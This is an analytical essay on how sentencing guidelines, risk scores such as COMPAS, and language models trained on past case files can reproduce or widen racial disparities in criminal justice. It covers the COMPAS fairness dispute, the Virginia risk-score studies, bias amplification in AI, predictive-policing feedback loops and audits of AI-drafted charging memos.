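The U.S. Sentencing Commission departed from past sentencing practice in two important areas. It thought judges had given probation to too many people convicted of fraud, tax evasion and other economic crimes, so it recommended short prison terms for many of them. For drugs, it built its sentencing table around the minimums that Congress had set in 1986, including the 100-to-1 rule for crack and powder cocaine. Judges could not consider race or socioeconomic status, and an offender's employment record was not ordinarily a reason to depart from the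 guidelines.

The racial gap in federal sentences still grew. In a 1993 study for the Justice Department, Douglas McDonald and Kenneth Carlson found that white, Black and Hispanic offenders had received similar sentences on average in the years just before the guidelines took full effect. In 1989 and 1990, Black offenders' prison sentences were about 40% longer than white offenders'. The crack rule was the largest cause. McDonald and Carlson estimated that treating crack and powder cocaine equally would have eliminated the Black-white gap in cocaine trafficking sentences.

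Much of the new disparity therefore came from a rule that Congress had recently written rather than from the 10,000 old cases. A prescriptive rule can remove a disparity or create one, depending on its drafters' choices. But people can read the rule and argue about it, which is much harder to do with an average hidden inside a statistical model.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Risk assessments use patterns in past court and police records to estimate the chance that someone will offend again, while sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence. One of the best-known risk assessments is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts and other agencies.

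*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced a new charge within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
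| Flagged as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk. After controlling for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, they still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind.

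Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the test's accuracy. Its main argument was that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending whatever the person's race. The last row of the table supports this argument. A flag was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, so a judge did not need to know a defendant's race to interpret a high score.

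Both sides had their arithmetic right. They were using different standards of fairness, and these standards conflict whenever recorded reoffending rates differ. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and S the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false-flag rate F, meaning the share of non-reoffenders who get a flag, must then be

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × S

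Suppose a score met Northpointe's standard exactly, so that 60% of the people labelled high risk in each group went on to reoffend, and suppose it also labelled 60% of the reoffenders in each group high risk. With the Broward County reoffending rates, about 42% of Black defendants who did not reoffend would be wrongly labelled high risk, compared with about 26% of white defendants who did not reoffend. To equalise these error rates, at least one of the two 60% figures would have to differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never makes a mistake, but neither is realistic here.

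Buchman (2025) takes this "impossibility theorem" to mean that algorithmic bias is inevitable without deliberate intervention. But intervention can't satisfy both standards either, and can only change which group bears which kind of error.

Which standard matters more depends on how a court uses the score. If a flag leads to jail, the false-flag rate measures how often people in each group are jailed by mistake, and ProPublica's complaint is serious. Calibration matters to a judge who wants to know what a score means. However, both sides used recorded offences to measure reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate how often Black people reoffend, and Northpointe's defence is much weaker.

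### What Virginia's judges did with risk scores

Virginia offers better evidence about what happens when judges receive such scores. In 2002 the state introduced a statewide risk assessment for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have been recommended for jail or prison. Officials had built it from the records of 1,500 people to predict whether someone would be convicted of a new felony within three years. The assessment recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, for those with low scores.

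The score added up points for age, gender, criminal record, employment, marital status and details of the offence. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations as an adult added only 9.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for low risk. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the recommendation itself probably changed the outcome.

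Overall incarceration didn't fall, though. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after the change, using ineligible defendants to account for other trends. Judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, and the two effects cancelled out. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho, reached a more favourable conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% more likely for fraud and 6% more likely for larceny. Defendants with such recommendations also received jail terms nearly a month shorter on average. These findings are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's result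 if people without a recommendation were treated more harshly.

The studies' findings differ more sharply on reoffending. Ho found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation against jail, compared with 25.7% when the judge rejected it. But judges may have jailed the people who looked more dangerous for reasons the score left out, and those people could have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff is less exposed to this problem, and there the people more likely to be jailed were less likely to face new felony charges over the next three years. It is therefore doubtful that following the tool's advice reduced reoffending.

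The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) warns that tools built on past arrests and charges tend to reproduce racial disparities. In Virginia, Black defendants had substantially higher scores than other defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap in sentences grew statewide. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without the scores, so using scores with a racial disparity did not necessarily widen the gap. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a relative increase of about 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

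The result was worse in courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants' sentences there became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' sentences, partly because of the scores themselves and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative to jail for low-risk defendants, judges were less likely to follow the advice if the defendant was Black. Tulane University says that Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive alternatives than similar white offenders, and that their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac did not find a statistically significant racial difference among low-risk defendants, so the studies disagree about where the disparity occurred. In both, however, judges' departures from the advice tended to favour white defendants.

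These gaps don't prove that judges were prejudiced. In a survey described in *Judging Risk*, a strong majority of Virginia judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. If Black defendants more often came before courts with few treatment programmes, that shortage could explain some of the difference.

### Does human review correct the tool?

Virginia law now requires a person to make each sentencing decision and not rely solely on an AI tool's recommendation (Virginia General Assembly). Judges in the earlier studies were already free to depart from a tool's recommendation, and they often did. In 2016, only 42% of the people rated low risk received an alternative sentence, and *Judging Risk* found extremely wide variation between judges. One judge reported paying little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to consulting psychics.

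Virginia judges don't seem to have simply accepted the computer's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found that the risk score influenced judges most in its first two years and less after that. But the exceptions judges made varied with defendants' age and race. At the same risk score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older ones. Many people would welcome that, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Among defendants with high scores, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones.

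The same discretion that protected young people therefore hurt Black defendants. Making judges follow the tool would not have solved this. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, and that of Black defendants by 3.7 points relative to white ones. The result for Black defendants weakened under other assumptions. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall.

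Advice can also influence judges in ways its designers don't expect. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. A reviewer can therefore introduce a disparity even when the information is accurate.

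Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider whenever they depart from the tool's advice. That might catch some biased departures, but it could also discourage leniency towards young people. A court would learn more by recording every departure, with the reason and the defendant's race, and checking whether judges make similar departures for similar defendants.

### How a draft differs from a score

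A judge in Virginia saw the recommendation as a ticked box on a cover sheet and could ignore it while reading the rest of the file. A prosecutor who receives a draft charging memo gets both a recommendation and an account of the crime. The prosecutor might reject the suggested charge but keep the draft's description of the defendant as "aggressive", or fail to notice that the draft left out a witness who supported the defence. To catch such an omission, the prosecutor has to go back to the police report, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

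Drafts are also harder to study than scores. Every defendant in Virginia had one score, so researchers could compare nearly identical people just above and below the cutoff, who received different advice. A memo has no such score, so although researchers can count how often a model recommends a felony charge, they also have to decide how to measure tone, emphasis and missing facts.

An AI-generated draft is in one respect easier to challenge than a commercial risk score. A lawyer can check the draft's statements against the evidence and rewrite them, but a defendant often can't examine the formula behind the score.

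COMPAS and the Virginia tool predicted later events, so researchers could wait and count the mistakes. A model trained on past charging decisions can't be checked this way, because what it learns to predict is the prosecutor's own choice. As with the Denver guidelines, high accuracy would mean only that the model agreed with the people who made the earlier decisions.

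## How does a disparity in the records become a disparity in a model's output?

Suppose a prosecutor's office has files on 2,000 people arrested for drug offences, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white. The two groups behaved identically, and their police reports differ only in the person's race and address. The office charged 60% of the Black arrestees and 40% of the white arrestees with felonies. Because the cases were otherwise alike, this 20-point disparity is discrimination. The office now fine-tunes a language model on the files to suggest a charge from a police report.

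### What training rewards

For each file, the model produces a probability q that the office charged a felony. The training program compares this with the recorded charge and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome. If the office charged felonies in a share p of similar cases, the average penalty is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

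The average penalty is lowest when the predicted rate, q, equals the recorded rate, p. For the Black arrestees, it is 0.673 for a prediction of 60%, 0.693 for 50% and 0.984 for 90%. A model that predicted 50% for everyone would treat the groups alike, as their behaviour warrants. But the formula has no term for whether a charge was justified, so the program would keep adjusting the model until it predicted 60% for Black arrestees and 40% for white arrestees.

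Training generally pushes a model towards p(outcome | description), the share of cases with a given description in the data that had a given outcome. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes language model training in the same terms, where the prompt is the description and the text that follows is the outcome.

Real models can get close to this target. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were usually well calibrated when they answered directly, meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. If those answers had been right only 60% of the time, lowering the probabilities would have reduced the penalty, and long training should make such an easy improvement. Trivia questions have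 correct answers, but a charging model's answer counts as "correct" if it matches what the office did.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of training data with output, though it concerns gender and jobs. It studied OLMo, a language model whose pretraining data are public. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers also had OLMo and two further-trained versions write over three million texts about these occupations. The base model's output followed the proportions in the data and exaggerated them. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even split in the data and 35 points from it in the output. This is a correlation, since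 nobody trained a second model on balanced text to see whether the skew would disappear.

### Deleting race but keeping the address

Now the office deletes race from every file but keeps the neighbourhood. Half the arrestees live in Northside, where 80% of them are Black, and half in Southside, where 80% are white. Northside's 1,000 files contain 480 felony charges against Black arrestees and 80 against white arrestees, a rate of 56%. Southside's rate is 44%. These two rates are now the best predictions the model can make, so its average prediction is

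0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6% for Black arrestees

0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 44% = 46.4% for white arrestees

The gap has fallen from 20 points to 7.2. Some of it remains because neighbourhood is a proxy for race. If one group makes up a share s of the arrestees in the first neighbourhood and the other group makes up the same share in the second, the remaining gap is 20 × (2s − 1)² points. It is zero when both neighbourhoods are evenly mixed and 16.2 points when s is 95%. Police reports contain other clues, such as surnames, and several weak clues together can indicate race as well as one strong clue.

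Dialect can also be a proxy for race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, chose conviction 36.8% of the time when the text was in African American English and 30.5% when it was in standard American English.

Proxies also make it hard to measure how much a model relies on race. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized American city to predict what will happen at the next hearing. When they changed only the defendant's race, leaving any proxies unchanged, the predicted probabilities moved by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.32 points when they changed the number of prior cases. The model predicted a higher chance for Black defendants of getting a public defender and of a finding of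 probable cause, which lets a case continue.

That small number covers only part of the racial disparity in the predictions. The test held prior cases and the clerk's notes fixed, so it left out any disparity that reached the model through them. Removing race, gender and age from the data barely reduced the model's accuracy. This could mean demographics mattered little in that court, or that the other inputs already contained the same information.

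### Why the likeliest answer can widen the gap

A draft memo has to recommend one charge, so the software must turn a probability into a choice. If it chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, the 7.2-point gap carries over into the drafts. It can instead always give the more likely answer, which has the practical advantage of producing the same recommendation each time for the same report.

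Under that rule, the model recommends a felony for everyone in Northside, because 56% is more than half, and for nobody in Southside. It therefore recommends a felony for 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees. The gap is now 60 points, three times as wide as in the old files, although the model never received anyone's race. It widened because the rule considers only whether a felony rate is above half, not how far above or below. If the office had left race in the files, the gap would have been 100 points.

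A version of the model that always gives the likelier answer matches the recorded decision in 56% of cases, while one that chooses in proportion to the probabilities matches it in about 51%. An office that tested both against its past charges would therefore prefer the first, which has the wider racial gap.

The rule widens the racial gap when one group's felony rate is above 50% and the other's is below. When both rates are on the same side of 50%, the gap in the recommendations disappears. For example, if the office had charged 90% of Black arrestees and 70% of white arrestees with felonies, the more likely answer would be a felony for everyone. The recommendation would then be harsher than the original charge for 10% of Black arrestees and 30% of white arrestees.

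Software can also use a setting between these two, called the temperature. Lower temperatures favour likely answers more strongly. With race in the files, a temperature of 0.7 would turn the 60% and 40% into about 64% and 36%, a gap of 28 points.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, measures amplification as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. By this measure, when the files contain neighbourhood but not race, always giving the likelier answer widens the gap by 40 points, while choosing answers in proportion to their probabilities narrows it by 12.8 points. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) made a similar comparison for gender, between labelled training images and a program's predictions about new images.

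*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification occurred mainly when a model could recognise a person's group more easily than the outcome it had to predict. Charging may often fit this description, because an address, which can suggest a person's race, appears at the top of a police report, whereas intent to sell drugs may depend on a few ambiguous facts. Amplification was also related to overconfidence, in which a model gives its answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies.

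Thaler and colleagues found that changing how OLMo picked words from its probabilities made little practical difference to the gender skew. But even the most extreme of their four settings were fairly mild, and none always picked the most likely word, so their result doesn't rule out the jump from 7.2 points to 60.

During training, a model predicts only the next token of real text, but when it drafts a long memo, it continues from its own earlier output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* notes that errors build up as a result. If the first paragraph calls the arrestee a dealer, the later paragraphs will probably fit that description, so a small difference in the chance of one early word could change the whole account.

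### What the files record and what they omit

The labels in the example are biased because prosecutors charged similar people differently. Labels can also be biased because they stand in for something else, as recorded offences did for reoffending in the COMPAS dispute. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that, under some conditions, a model with fewer inputs predicted true behaviour better than a complex model, even though the complex model predicted arrests better. Adding detail from a file, such as an address in a heavily policed neighbourhood, can therefore improve a model's measured accuracy while making it worse at predicting true behaviour.

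Checking such a tool against arrest records can make it look less biased than it is, because the check treats people with the same arrest history as equivalent. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that two such people may have offended at different rates if police were more likely to arrest one of them.

Selection bias arises earlier, when police decide whom to search. Suppose 10,000 Black and 10,000 white residents carry the same drugs. Police search Black residents twice as often, so they arrest 2,000 Black residents and 1,000 white residents. The prosecutor charges half of those arrested in each group with felonies. If a model learned to predict charges from these files, an audit of only those predictions would find no racial gap, because the felony rate is 50% for both groups. But two-thirds of the felony files describe a Black defendant,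 so a model trained on all these files and asked to write a sample report about a drug felony would describe a Black suspect about two times in three.

Selecting records from one place can also carry that place's practices to others. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a risk assessment built from data on 452 defendants in Ohio and now used by jurisdictions across the country.

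Missing records of dismissals can make a disparity look smaller. In the example of the 2,000 arrestees, suppose the prosecutor charged 200 people in each group with misdemeanours and released the remaining 200 Black and 400 white arrestees. If a release leaves no document, the files contain 600 felonies among 800 Black defendants (75%) and 400 among 600 white defendants (67%). The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 8 because the files omit the releases, and most of the people released were white. The model would also predict felony charges more often for both groups. And since the files contain no memo that recommends dropping a case, the model is unlikely to write one.

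Even a surviving file can have gaps that affect training. Rosen and Culotta identified events by searching the clerks' notes for set phrases. If a clerk used unusual wording, the search missed the event, and the model was trained as if it had not happened. Rosen and Culotta also found notes that clerks had entered under the wrong case number.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

These problems take a different form depending on how the old material reaches the model.

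| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on case files | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Most text has no charge label, so a skew comes from wording that links groups with crimes | The recorded charge is the answer the model learns to give | The model may copy the outcome of an old case that looks similar |
| Selection bias | Opinions and news stories favour serious or contested cases | The files cover only people whom local police arrested | The search can find only what the database contains |
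| Proxies | Names, dialects and places pick up associations from all kinds of text | Local street names and police phrases can predict local charges | Details in a new report can steer the search towards old cases with the same details |
| Missing cases | Dismissals rarely lead to published text | The office may have kept no memo on cases it dropped | The "similar cases" are nearly all prosecutions |

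The worked example describes fine-tuning, where the records affect the output most directly. In pretraining, the same penalty applies to every token, but few documents pair a police report with a charge. The shortage of text about dropped cases might help explain why Pulvino and colleagues found that models leaned towards the prosecution.

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested models on classification tasks, including guessing people's occupations from online biographies, and found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias in the results. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached the opposite conclusion about cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when a doctor quotes its survival rate instead of its death rate.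 They took two models with different pretraining and fine-tuned each on both models' instruction data, which teach a model to follow requests. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning did.

The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning on biographies teaches a model the answers that the researchers later test, whereas general instructions seldom touch on cognitive biases. A model fine-tuned on an office's charges is closer to the biography case, so the office's own files would probably matter most. But *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from earlier training can persist even when the fine-tuning data don't contain them.

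The evidence on retrieval is mixed. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested three search methods on questions about gender, and all three increased bias compared with no retrieval. Retrieving as few as three documents raised it sharply. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, covered more than 13 types of bias and found that retrieval reduced bias overall, although asking the model to reason step by step increased it. Neither result establishes how retrieving court opinions from 1975 would affect a model's bias. The effect probably depends on the documents and the question.

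### What later training can hide

Developers usually train a pretrained model further so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. This can weaken a skew. In the study by Thaler and colleagues, the gender split within an occupation was on average 35 points from even in the base model's output, but 21 and 25 points in the output of the two further-trained versions. One of these versions overrepresented women in most occupations. The old pattern was still visible, however, because women's share increased less in jobs that people traditionally associate with men.

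Later training can also make probabilities more extreme. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same model. The version trained to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, because that training also uses cross-entropy. The version trained further on which of two answers people prefer was significantly miscalibrated, and other models with similar training were typically overconfident. If this happened with charges, a model might turn the 60% and 40% in the office's files into 75% and 25%. The gap would then be 50 points even if the software chose in proportion to the probabilities.

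A third possibility is that later training hides a racial association from the most obvious tests. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 with the version given this later training. They asked openly whether the models agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits. The rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the trained one. But when they only asked the models to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

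The trained model appeared to treat "black" and "white" as colours in these ambiguous prompts, so its training against racial bias may not have applied. When the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller version so that it represented the words as races, the rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The larger model's rate was only 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake. A police report plainly describes people, so the 91.4% figure may reflect the ambiguity of colour words more than how the model would treat a defendant. The experiment still shows that a model can reject a racist statement and still use the association behind it.

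### When the output becomes new data

Suppose the office uses the model that always gives the likelier answer. In the next 2,000 cases, prosecutors accept its recommendation half the time, without regard to race, and charge the other half as before. The felony rate becomes 70% for Black arrestees and 30% for white arrestees. If the office then retrains the model on these charges, the new training data will have a 40-point gap, up from 20 points in the original files. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data later used to train it.

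The best-known research on such loops concerns predictive policing, the use of software and past crime records to decide where police should patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

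Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from the company PredPol on the city's drug crime records. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data used for later predictions. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

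The study has limits. The Markup (2021) noted that it used no PredPol predictions, because the researchers had run the algorithm themselves. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company concedes that selective enforcement can skew drug-crime data. People may also commit drug crimes away from home, which would make estimates based on where they live misleading. The researchers' organisation, HRDAG, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative over time.

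Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why this happens using a simple model, an urn of red and black balls representing past crime records in two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the city's only patrol to the area that colour represents. If the patrol finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The area with more balls gets more visits, so it gains balls faster, while crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

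If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate. Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to compare the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

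Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. If these reports and police discoveries count equally, the study's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. That is much closer to 56.7% than to 100%, but it assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and they rarely report drug sales.

Ensign and colleagues also tested a remedy. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, this brought each area's share of patrols close to the correct level. A prosecutor's office could do something similar by recording which charges followed an AI draft and giving them less weight in later training. But it would still have no outside source, comparable to residents' reports of crime, for checking what the right charge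 would have been.

### Bias that passes through a race-blind stage

A prosecutor who treats every file alike can still pass on a disparity that began with the police, as in the earlier example of 200 heroin arrests. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer 2023) describes a real case from North Carolina, where police arrested a white man and a Black man for breaking and entering in July 2017. Their criminal records were indistinguishable, so a model given both files without race would recommend the same charge, even if closer policing had produced the Black man's record.

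Lu and Mungan (2026) argue in *Contagious Discrimination* that police bias can also worsen a plea deal directly. In their mathematical model, the probability p that police charge someone is higher for Black people than for white people. Prosecutors and judges don't discriminate, and everyone who goes to trial has the same chance q of conviction. A conviction brings a sentence, which does harm z to the defendant, and a criminal record, which does further harm s, such as lost job prospects, now and in a later period. The prosecutor makes the harshest offer that the defendant will accept.

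Part of the benefit of an acquittal is keeping a clean record. Someone who expects the police to return has less chance of keeping it clean, so an acquittal is worth less to that person and a harsher plea becomes acceptable. The sentence in the offer is

o = qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s

which increases with p. As an illustration, let the chance of conviction be 50%, the sentence after trial 24 months, and the cost of a record equal to 6 months in each period. A defendant with a 20% chance of being charged again would accept 6.3 months, while one with a 40% chance would accept 6.6.

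That difference is only about nine days. In this two-period model, it cannot exceed a quarter of s times the difference in p, so the effect is large only if a record is very damaging. A record that follows someone for decades could be that damaging. The argument also depends on defendants weighing their future prospects in roughly this way, and Lu and Mungan acknowledge criticism that lawyers and psychological biases can distort bargaining. They cite a study by Kutateladze and colleagues in which Black and Hispanic defendants were more likely than white defendants to get plea offers that included incarceration, after controlling for criminal history and the severity of the crime. This finding fits the theory, but also other explanations, such as differences in access to private lawyers.

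The theory requires only that defendants expect biased policing, so those who overestimate the bias would also accept worse deals. If police decide whom to arrest based partly on who is convicted and sentenced, the harsher pleas would seem to justify more arrests in the same group. Lu and Mungan therefore recommend that police departments not evaluate officers by the final outcomes of their arrests.

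If the files revealed race or a proxy for it, a language model fine-tuned on these pleas would learn that longer sentences are normal for the group. An auditor who reviewed the prosecutor's decisions to find the source of the disparity would find none that took race into account.

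## Do language models treat defendants differently by race?

An output audit tests a finished model without examining its training data. The auditor gives the model two versions of a case that differ only in the defendant's race, or in something that suggests it, and compares the answers. Economists developed the method to study employers. They sent identical résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names received more callbacks, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

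If a model consistently gives harsher answers for Black defendants in such a test, that is discrimination in the sense used here. The test can't show whether old records or other training documents caused the difference.

### Charging memos from real police reports

Pulvino and colleagues ran the audit that comes closest to everyday legal drafting. They obtained suitable police reports from 2022 and 2023 from departments in Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and picked 20 at random. Each described an arrest for a minor offence such as shoplifting or drug possession. They made 30 versions of each report, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among white men. Each version also stated the man's race, as police reports usually do.

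They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a ChatGPT model, to write a memo on each version and score the case, on what became a scale from 0 to 100. A score above 50 favoured prosecution. A lower one favoured dismissal or diversion, which sends the person to a programme such as drug treatment instead of court. There were four prompts, a short and a detailed one for a prosecutor's assistant and the same pair for a defence lawyer's. Because the model can answer the same question differently each time, the team submitted every version 30 times. They also repeated the exercise with a legal flaw added to each report, which gives

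20 reports × 30 names × 30 runs × 4 prompts × 2 versions = 144,000 memos

The researchers had expected to find racial bias, but white arrestees scored only 0.45 points higher than Black arrestees. Higher scores leaned toward prosecution, and a difference this small could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.9 to 2.5 points, depending on how much the scores varied, so it could have missed a gap of about a point. A gap of that size would seldom change a recommendation, because the average score was above 70 and only cases close to 50 would be affected.

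The high scores also make the result less reassuring. A model that recommends prosecution for nearly everyone has little room to treat one group worse, and Pulvino and colleagues suggest that this tendency may have overwhelmed any effect of race. More balanced cases might have produced a different result.

### The lean towards prosecution

The added flaws came in three grades. A minor flaw was something like a small inconsistency in the report. A moderate one cast doubt on whether a court would accept some of the evidence, and a severe one undermined the whole case. The study's regression results imply these average scores for Black arrestees, with white arrestees about half a point higher throughout:

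| Prompt | No added flaw | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Defence, detailed | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Minor and moderate flaws barely changed the scores. A severe flaw brought the average below 50, but only when the prompt was detailed. In one report, police stopped a man for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, which the First Amendment protects, and then found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs as evidence, but the model recommended prosecution and cited the "seriousness of the offense". It did recommend dismissal when a report plainly stated that police had the wrong person. Overall, it recommended prosecution in 36% of the memos that mentioned a legal problem.

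The defence results are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because those prompts asked how the prosecutor was likely to proceed. A high score could therefore be an accurate forecast of what prosecutors do. But some memos are hard to justify even as forecasts. One predicted that the prosecutor would file drug charges, even though it noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. The short prosecutor prompt offered only charging or dismissing and did not mention diversion, which may partly explain its higher scores.

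Pulvino and colleagues argue that a model's lean towards charging can have unequal effects even if the model ignores race, because police arrest Black people at higher rates. In an invented example, police arrest 200 of every 10,000 Black residents and 100 of every 10,000 white residents for minor offences, and prosecutors charge half of those arrested in each group. If the model's memos persuade prosecutors to charge 70% instead, 40 more Black residents and 20 more white residents of every 10,000 in each group face charges.

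The effect would be larger if police also arrest Black people on weaker evidence, as Petersilia suspected in California. A model that overlooks weak evidence could lead prosecutors to charge people they would otherwise have released, including a larger share of Black arrestees than of other arrestees. Pulvino and colleagues also point to research suggesting that some prosecutors use their discretion to offset disparities that arose earlier in a case. A tool that pushes every case towards charges gives prosecutors less opportunity to do this.

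GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, which limits what the study can show about current tools. Pulvino and colleagues compare it to a low-resolution camera that may have been unable to pick up a detail like a name. That can't fully explain their result, because the reports stated the man's race outright. They worry that newer models could lean less towards prosecution but respond more to race, which only new tests can settle.

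### Names and dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied the GPT-2 conviction rates in the previous section, got a very different result without mentioning race. They showed models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and asked about the writer. In one test, according to Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, they told models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the writer had committed first-degree murder and made them choose between a life sentence and death. Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* reports that the models chose death about 23% of the time for writers of Standard American English and more often for writers of African American English.

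When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the same models gave much more positive answers. The associations triggered by dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments with people, and were closest to those from before the civil rights movement. Developers had used human feedback to curb open racism in the models, but this had no effect on the dialect bias, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

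The models chose between a life sentence and a death sentence with little information beyond a few tweets, which no court would do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the association exists than of how much it would affect a real sentence.

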